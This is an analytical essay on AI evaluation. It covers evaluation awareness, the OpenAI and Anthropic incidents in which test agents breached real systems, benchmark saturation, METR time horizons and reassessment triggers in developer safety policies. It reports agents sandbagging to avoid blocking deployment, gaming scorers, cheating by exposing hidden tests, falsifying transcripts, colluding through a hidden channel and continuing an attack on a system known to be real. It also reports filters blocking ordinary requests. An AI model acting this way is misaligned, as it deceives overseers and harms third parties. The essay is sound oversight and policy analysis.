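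Language models may be able to tell tests from real use without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activity of six public models when a prompt mentioned a real user and when it mentioned an AI evaluator, and used the difference to score new prompts. Given one prompt from a real conversation and one from a benchmark, the score at each model's best layer ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it thought it was in a test, and the score barely predicted which answers would contain one. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test. But benchmark questions also differ in style from ordinary chat, so the score may partly reflect that difference rather than anything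 like a belief about testing.

Models that recognise a test don't always behave better. In some scenarios, o3 reasoned more and more about how its work might be graded or checked, which OpenAI calls metagaming, while its rate of misbehaviour stayed high. In a scenario about falsifying logs, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% between the late version and the released o3. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to behave for the right reasons or just stopped writing down its reasoning about grading. In another scenario, where OpenAI told the model that a high score would block its deployment, the share of answers in which it deliberately did badly rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even this small share would matter a great deal to anyone who uses a capability score to decide when to reassess.

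Other researchers find less to worry about. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who added and removed statements of test awareness in public reasoning models and saw at most small effects on the answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate for frontier models, though it adds that models are probably sometimes aware without showing it. Much of the disagreement may come from differences between the tests, since a scenario that offers a model an obvious chance to misbehave looks more like a trap than an ordinary question does.

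System cards from 2026 mostly report that newer models show more awareness of being tested. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 stated this awareness at a significantly higher rate than earlier models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic also found a higher rate in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos. He adds that one of Anthropic's automated measures showed the opposite, but Anthropic thought that measure was wrong.

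Anthropic tried to measure how test awareness affected Mythos Preview's behaviour by suppressing internal signals linked to recognising tests and monitoring. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the April card, the model then cooperated more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Even the altered model misbehaved less than the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that test awareness made the results look better but does not explain most of the improvement over those models.

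Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's output too often included statements that it was in a test.

#### Making tests more realistic

The natural remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real work. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that OpenAI built tests from production data in December 2025 and found far less awareness of being tested than in its usual pre-release tests. In samples of real traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of its staff's Codex conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. The two figures come from different models, but both are far below the rates in the invented scenarios.

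Realistic tests are hard to build because models have mistaken ideas about the world. Hobbhahn describes a test in which OpenAI's o4-mini would not accept that its successor could be called anything but GPT-5, so the testers had to rewrite the whole scenario around that belief. Models can also be wrong about the current date and treat the correct date as a sign that the scenario is fake. Tests built from recent traffic avoid much of this problem, but they can't cover uses that haven't begun yet.

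### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. It ran the agents without the usual safeguards to find the limits of their ability, and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing site. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, with a smaller part from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release.

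METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could get passing marks on exercises they couldn't solve. Some exercises seem to have been impossible. 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in the channel were among these.

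OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few per cent of them ever used the channel. Someone who tested a single agent would most likely have seen nothing unusual. According to METR, the group also reached results that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents put their own exercises at risk by running experiments to gather information for the rest. A test that marks each agent separately would record those agents as failures, even though they made the group more capable.

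Agents were also more likely to join the attack the longer OpenAI let them work, and some had far more reasoning time than OpenAI's customers can buy. These agents knew that a scorer would judge them, and this knowledge motivated their misconduct. METR describes them joining the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

The models' behaviour in the incident is a poor guide to their behaviour in OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold. This finding is plausible, even though OpenAI has an obvious interest in it.

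METR's evidence has limits as well. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on the week of the attack and relied heavily on AI agents to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements may describe different records. Either way, assessors who rely on transcripts need a copy that the agent can't alter.

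### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

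Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. The exercise required the models to look for a hidden piece of data, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

Three models took part, and each reacted differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and continued. Mythos 5 suspected early on that its target was real but then decided it was not, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic hopes that newer models respond better but warns that six runs in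 three different exercises are not a controlled comparison.

In the 2025 study, a model behaved better when it suspected a test, but here the models became more dangerous because they mistakenly believed that everything was a test. An assessor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour will always be somewhat worse than the test result.

### How much was ordinary error

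Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which seems right, since checking the network before the tests would probably have prevented them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes a similar case about OpenAI, pointing to gaps in monitoring and governance and to warning signs that staff missed.

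Security engineers have long known that software can pass in a test environment and fail in production. They keep the two environments separate, give test machines as little access as possible, and watch new releases closely. OpenAI's recommendations include these basic practices, which would have stopped much of what happened.

In these cases, though, the system under test found the opening itself. Ordinary software doesn't look for a way out, so when an engineer leaves a test server online, an outsider usually has to find the weakness. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI regards the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Better configuration would make such incidents rarer, but the assessor of a test environment now has to ask what the model inside it could do, which may be what the test is meant to measure.

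### Risk before public release

Much of the activity that preceded the Hugging Face attack took place during training, as the dates in OpenAI's report show:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to get past the block on internet access |
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin to leave messages for one another |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
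| 27 June | A security alert leads to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that it can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that connects its agents to the break-in |

After the July shutdown, OpenAI followed good security practice for a software flaw. It blocked the route the agents had used, removed a shared password, and told the service's developer about the flaw. Two days later it restarted the tests, and agents soon found another flaw. The repairs had fixed the first flaw but hadn't changed the agents' habit of searching for flaws, which training had sometimes rewarded. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, and that some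 early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

A review tied to public release would not have covered the main model, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. Anthropic's incidents began in April but became known only in late July. The two affected organisations it was able to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Internal use carries risk too. While Anthropic's staff were using Opus 5 before release, the company found that the model occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions to finish users' tasks. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, but at a company that generates millions of completions, that rate could mean hundreds of attempts.

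Developers therefore need to assess a model before giving it powerful tools in training, before running large numbers of agents in a test, and before letting staff use it. Anthropic already tests several versions of a model during training, and it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026. California now requires large developers to report on risks from internal use. Full assessments at every stage would be slow and expensive, so the early ones could focus on whether the model can escape its environment and what it could reach if it did.

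The payroll company faces a smaller version of the same problem. If it plans to assess its agent just before launch but first runs a six-week pilot on the live payroll database, the agent could expose or change real people's pay before anyone has assessed it. The company should either assess the agent before the pilot or run the pilot on a copy of the database with invented names and salaries.

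## How quickly capability tests stop being informative

Assessing the payroll agent before its pilot is worthwhile only if the tests can still distinguish one model from the next. Model M solved 12 of 40 security exercises in March, so a later model could score much higher. If Model M's successor solves 39, testers would call the exercises saturated, because even a far more capable model could solve only one more.

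Other tests fail before models reach the top mark. Some questions may have wrong answers or faulty marking, or the solutions may have been in a model's training data, so scores depend partly on errors and memory. In either case, a company can complete every scheduled and triggered assessment on time and learn almost nothing, because the test no longer responds to changes in ability.

### How METR computes a time horizon

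Most benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring the length of task that a model can complete, which has no fixed maximum. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks on which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. The model then attempts each task six times in a scaffold. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

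P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that a human completes in time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and b at 1, the model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The model succeeds on about half of such tasks, but its chance of success varies widely from one task to another. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic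 marking. The people METR times start without any background on them, so an employee who knew the project would often be quicker.

### Doubling times and what they depend on

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated how fast the horizon was growing:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
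| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated growth rate depends greatly on the choice of window. With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about 17-fold at 89 days. The shorter doubling time may reflect a real acceleration, but it rests on at most 11 leading models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. Later estimates fall in between. In May 2026 AISI put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives four months.

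The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes on the new suite, although the model hadn't changed. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. The post leaves open whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which could affect the trend. It also didn't vary the choice of tasks, and METR's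 own change of tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. An organisation could reasonably use the trend to plan how often to test, but it shouldn't treat a model's horizon as a precise limit on what the model can do.

### A ceiling at 16 hours

A scale measured in hours has no upper limit, but METR's tasks only go up to a certain length. To estimate the 50% point, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half the time. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, the fitted curve extends past the data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs on the longest tasks can change the estimate substantially.

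The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Even on this larger suite, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as "nearly saturated". On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The improved suite had measured the best models precisely for a little over three months.

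Cheating is a different problem for capability tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests.

Suppose a model solves a task honestly in two of six runs, fails in two and cheats in two. Its success rate is 33% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 67% if the tester counts it as success, and 50% if the tester discards those runs. Each choice is defensible. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task properly, and the ability to get into the marking system is itself worrying. METR got three widely different time horizons for Sol depending on how it treated cheating, so none would be much use as a trigger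 for reassessment. Prompts and scaffolds can also change how often a model cheats.

### One test that filled up and one that was faulty

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of maths problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) gives the best score at launch in July 2025 as about 5%, or two or three of the original 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of the tier with 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, 14 months after launch.

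The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if four in ten of the original answers had been wrong, a model as good as Astra would have scored over 50% at launch. But the tier contained uncorrected errors for most of its existence, and low scores made them hard to notice because a failure on a faulty question looks the same as a failure on a difficult one.

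SWE-bench Verified gives a model real software bugs to repair and runs automatic tests on the repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models failed most often and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so a rise from 75% to 80% could mean that models program better or that they have memorised more answers. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September, more than six months after the audit.

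Saturation can also depend on the set-up. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with only one of ARC Prize's two harnesses, and a better model could still score much higher with the other.

### What a test costs

METR launches about 1,000 runs for a time horizon evaluation, which should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to connect the model, choose a scaffold, restart runs when something breaks, and check suspicious successes by hand. METR doesn't have the capacity to test every important model, and its tracker lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a time horizon.

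Outside testers don't always get much time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API and tested it on five tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary and examined only how the model might speed up AI research at Anthropic. It didn't try to verify the company's compliance with any threshold or assess the model's alignment. METR would have had little time to investigate anything odd it found near the end of the ten days.

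The computing bill can be large too. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that benchmark runs with frontier models were becoming more expensive. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reported in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) that on GDPx, a new test of long professional tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51.41 per task and Gemini 4 Carbon $16.29. At the higher price, running 200 such tasks six times each would cost about $62,000, a sum that would matter to a payroll office but hardly to a model developer.

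Human time may become the tighter limit. Each time the horizon doubles, testers need tasks that take people about twice as long, and people have to do those tasks to establish how hard they are. If three experts each did 31 tasks of 40 hours, they would need 3,720 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work for one person, assuming nobody fails or gives up.

### Harder tests

The most direct response to saturation is a harder test. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced one in November, with tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. The best model scored 12%. Tamindir reports that every model scored zero in law and only one scored above zero in finance. Like a saturated test, a test that every model fails can miss progress, since a model could improve considerably in law and still score zero.

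GDPx may also be vulnerable to the problem that damaged SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks were written by fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. These start-ups know how to write difficult tasks, but they could also sell similar material to the developers whose models are being tested. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind GDPx, plans to update it every three to six months, which should reduce this risk.

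METR took longer. In January it wrote that it was working to raise the ceiling of its measurements, and it published new results almost ten months later, on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If the horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown more than fivefold while METR was building and running the new tests.

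The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Models still did badly on these. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models still have room to improve on these tasks, but people have to mark some of them, which is slower and less consistent than automatic marking.

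### Measuring real work

A company can also track how often AI succeeds at the work its staff give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

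In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that AI is 80% reliable on real tasks lasting about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and broken tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

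Part of that gap comes from comparing different workers. Naam notes that an expert may do a benchmark task up to ten times faster than the people whose times METR uses. If so, the gaps would shrink but remain three- to fourfold. His argument is strongest against forecasts of research automation based on benchmark scores alone. It is weaker for security, because an attacker can choose the tidy, checkable tasks that models do best.

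Data on how AI systems perform in real work takes months to collect, and outsiders depend on what companies release. Staff who trust an agent will also give it harder problems, which can keep its success rate from rising even as it improves.

### Studies with people

Some risks depend mainly on how much a model helps a person. Testers can measure this by randomly giving some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, then comparing how many in each group complete a task. This method still works after a benchmark has saturated, and it accounts for human skill, which automatic tests leave out.

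But such trials are slow. Suppose 20% of people can complete a difficult exercise unaided and 40% can with the model. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the exercise takes two days, that is 320 days of participants' time, not counting recruitment, ethical review and analysis. The study could easily take several months, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model.

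### Expert judgement

When no single test is conclusive, experts can weigh several kinds of weak evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up its work. In November they concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models.

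Eleven weeks is slightly longer than the average gap of 74 days between Anthropic's recent Opus releases. Outsiders also can't easily check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Access to internal data probably made the researchers' judgement better than an outsider's, but a customer has to take much of it on trust. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

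### Arguing from safeguards

When testers can no longer show that a model is unable to do something dangerous, its developer can argue that safeguards would prevent the harm. The developer assumes the model has the ability, lists the ways somebody might misuse it, and has skilled testers try to get past the filters, account checks and monitoring. This avoids the need for ever harder capability tests, but it doesn't work for models with public weights.

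The GDPx results show why testers need to study safeguards separately. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and without the three fields where the filters operated, Astra would have come first. The filters clearly blocked some ordinary requests, but that is little evidence of whether they would stop an attacker who can rephrase a request a thousand times.

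Testing safeguards well may take days or weeks, and the results can go out of date faster than a capability score. One published jailbreak can defeat a filter overnight, and a supplier can loosen the filter without telling anyone. The payroll company uses a simpler safeguard, a clerk who approves each correction. IT can confirm in a few minutes that the agent still can't submit corrections itself. Checking that the clerk really reads the corrections, by giving them some that are deliberately wrong, might take an afternoon.

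## Rules that start a new assessment in AI developers' safety policies

The payroll company can check its clerk and its own agent, but it relies on the developer of Model M to find out whether the model has become good at cyberattacks. Since 2023, leading developers have published policies on when they will test their models for dangerous capabilities and how they will respond to the results. The policies are voluntary and deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Each policy needs triggers, which are rules for when the next assessment is due.

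### What sets off an assessment

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A report at least every six months | Small improvements that add up | Anything dangerous that happens between the dates |
| Effective compute | A test at each fourfold increase | Larger training runs, before they finish | Gains from tools, prompts and longer reasoning |
| Measured capability | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself | Dangerous skill, whatever produced it | Skills that nobody tests, or that tests understate |
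| Change in the system | New tools, fine-tuning, first use by staff | Changes that somebody plans or records | Silent updates and new techniques elsewhere |
| Incident | Agents break out of a test | Failures that nobody predicted | Harm that nobody notices |

A deadline is the easiest trigger to enforce, because it is clear whether it has passed. But it falls on the same date regardless of what has happened since the last test.

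Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computation as before and its methods are three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Developers can estimate it before a training run starts, so they can plan tests around it. However, it doesn't change when somebody gives a finished model a better scaffold or a larger token budget, even if the model's results improve greatly.

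A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards or a new decision. It is closer to what people worry about, but it can't trigger the test that shows whether a model has reached it. Something else, such as a deadline or a new model, has to prompt that test, and only then can the result lead to a fuller assessment.

Incidents provide evidence that no test could, but only after something has gone wrong and been discovered. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in a week after the break-in ended.

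### Compute triggers in the early policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for testing models before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled and after every major algorithmic breakthrough. Staff would test versions fine-tuned for misuse, with no safeguards, and send a monthly report to the company's leaders and board.

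OpenAI also worked through an example in which the trigger was unrelated to compute. Staff discover a much better prompting technique and now forecast that a model still in training will reach the highest level of cyber risk within six months. They ask for an urgent decision, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has adequate safeguards. The draft therefore already allowed for abilities that come from better elicitation, but only if someone discovers the technique and reports it.

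Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed at most three months between evaluations. Version 2.0, from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after the main training, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The six-month limit covered some changes that a compute trigger misses. Google DeepMind's first framework reportedly used a sixfold increase in effective compute and a time limit.

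The faster effective compute grows, the more often such a rule triggers a new assessment. If effective compute grows G-fold a year, a k-fold increase takes 12 × log(k) / log(G) months. The growth rates in the table are illustrative and are not estimates for any company. The 9-fold and 81-fold rates come from an example that Anthropic uses to explain what doubling the rate of progress would mean.

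| Trigger | Growth of 9-fold a year | Growth of 15-fold a year | Growth of 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.8 months | 3.1 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold | 7.6 months | 6.1 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold | 9.8 months | 7.9 months | 4.9 months |

When progress in training speeds up, a compute trigger starts new assessments more often without anyone rewriting the policy, while a six-month deadline keeps the same schedule. Between deadlines, effective compute would grow threefold at the slowest of these rates and ninefold at the fastest.

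Anthropic's first policy also required a sixfold buffer, a safety margin between the current model and a threshold, which is different from a sixfold trigger. At 15-fold annual growth, a model with exactly that buffer would reach the threshold after 7.9 months of further scaling, while a fourfold trigger would require a new test after 6.1 months, leaving the developer about 1.8 months to respond. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques.

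### Setting a date from a measured capability

A developer that measures the dangerous ability itself can calculate when to test again. Suppose it would need stronger safeguards for a model with a time horizon of 16 hours on hacking tasks, and its current model scores four hours. Four quantities matter:

- D, the time in which the ability doubles, here 4 months, close to several recent estimates for time horizons;
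- B, the threshold divided by the measurement, here 16/4 = 4;
- e, the factor by which the test may understate the ability, here 1.5;
- R, the time the developer needs to respond, here 1 month.

The model's real horizon could be 4 × 1.5 = 6 hours. The ability would then have to double 1.4 times to reach 16 hours, since log₂(16/6) is about 1.4, and this would take 5.7 months. Subtracting the month for the response gives the latest date for the next test:

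D × log₂(B/e) − R = 4 × log₂(4/1.5) − 1 ≈ 4.7 months

These numbers are also only an illustration. The result depends heavily on e, which is usually the least certain of the four:

| Factor by which the test understates ability | Next test due if D is 4 months | Next test due if D is 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 7.0 months | 5.0 months |
| 1.5 | 4.7 months | 3.2 months |
| 2 | 3.0 months | 2.0 months |
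| 3 | 0.7 months | 0.2 months |
| 6 | Overdue | Overdue |

AISI found a factor of 6 between a small and a large token budget. If the true factor is that large, the model has already passed the threshold, and the developer should strengthen its safeguards now instead of scheduling another test.

We can also use the formula to judge Anthropic's decision in 2024 to double its time limit from three months to six. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and some of them lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. It wrote that the three-month limit had made teams prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. In the formula, a more thorough test lowers e, which allows a longer interval. Cutting e from 2 to 1.5 adds 1.7 months when D is 4 months. To justify the full three extra months, better testing would have to cut e by a factor of about 1.7.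 That seems possible if the rushed tests left out basic techniques, but Anthropic didn't publish such a calculation.

The formula fails when the horizon jumps abruptly. Suppose the developer measures the four-hour horizon on 1 January and schedules the next test for 20 May. In March it finishes a new model with a horizon of 20 hours. Even if D accurately described the average pace across many models, the new model could be in use for two months before anyone tested it. A larger safety margin helps only if the jump is smaller than the margin.

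The remedy is a second rule requiring staff to test every new model before using it, whatever the schedule. Tests during training would help too. If effective compute rose tenfold during a training run, a rule requiring a test at every fourfold increase would lead to one test during the run, and a rule requiring one at every doubling would lead to three. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

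### Risk Reports instead of a fixed multiple

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which introduced Risk Reports. These cover the company's models, their abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk together. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months and has no compute-based trigger for a new assessment.

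Anthropic must also publish an analysis of a single model between reports in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used only by its staff could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has analysed. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish.

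In the changelog, Anthropic describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite, so its reasons for dropping the fourfold rule have to be inferred from its other explanations. In 2024 it wrote that specific testing methods can become outdated and that predefined tests may miss emerging risks. In the current policy, it writes that it can't yet set detailed rules in advance for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A fixed compute multiple has the same weakness, particularly now that developers improve models so much through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. There is a good case for no longer relying on it alone.

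But Anthropic could have kept the fourfold increase in effective compute as a backstop. An outsider with access to the company's records could check whether that threshold had been reached, whereas "significantly more capable" leaves much more room for argument. The 30-day limit has a similar gap, because it runs from the day Anthropic determines that an internal model poses much greater risk, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. Anthropic's review before internal deployment could prompt an early determination, and the company must explain its decisions about such models in the next Risk Report.

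### A threshold that depends on expectations

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company will consider it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects twice the earlier rate of progress, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and Anthropic thinks the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

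This has been hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than the company would like. It had already promised to report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That was a sensible way to handle an uncertain measurement, because the duty to report depended on comparing two models, which is easier than judging whether a model has crossed the threshold.

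Anthropic then revised the definition in April and again in July. The July revision excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall rate constant.

METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The threshold is a doubling, which falls within that interval, so the estimate does not settle whether it was reached. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

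On 10 November Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had said that the model did not meet it, though the judgement was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the system card was about a single model and the statement to regulators was about where the company expects its research to go.

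A trigger based on expectations can give a developer time to prepare, which a trigger based on finished models often can't. But it is less clear what Anthropic must do when its expectation-based trigger is met. Its policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, so the requirement may not yet apply if no existing model crosses it. Anthropic could remove the doubt by commissioning the review anyway.

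### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's 2023 draft had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical. Its replacement, *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lower levels had been useful for comparing models even if they rarely changed a decision. They could also have shown that a model was approaching High.

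On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. It acted before it was sure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the consequences:

- OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools.
- If an alert suggested a serious security violation, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
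- Many Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation it covered. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. These measures responded to the Hugging Face incident as well as to Astra, so the threshold doesn't fully explain them.

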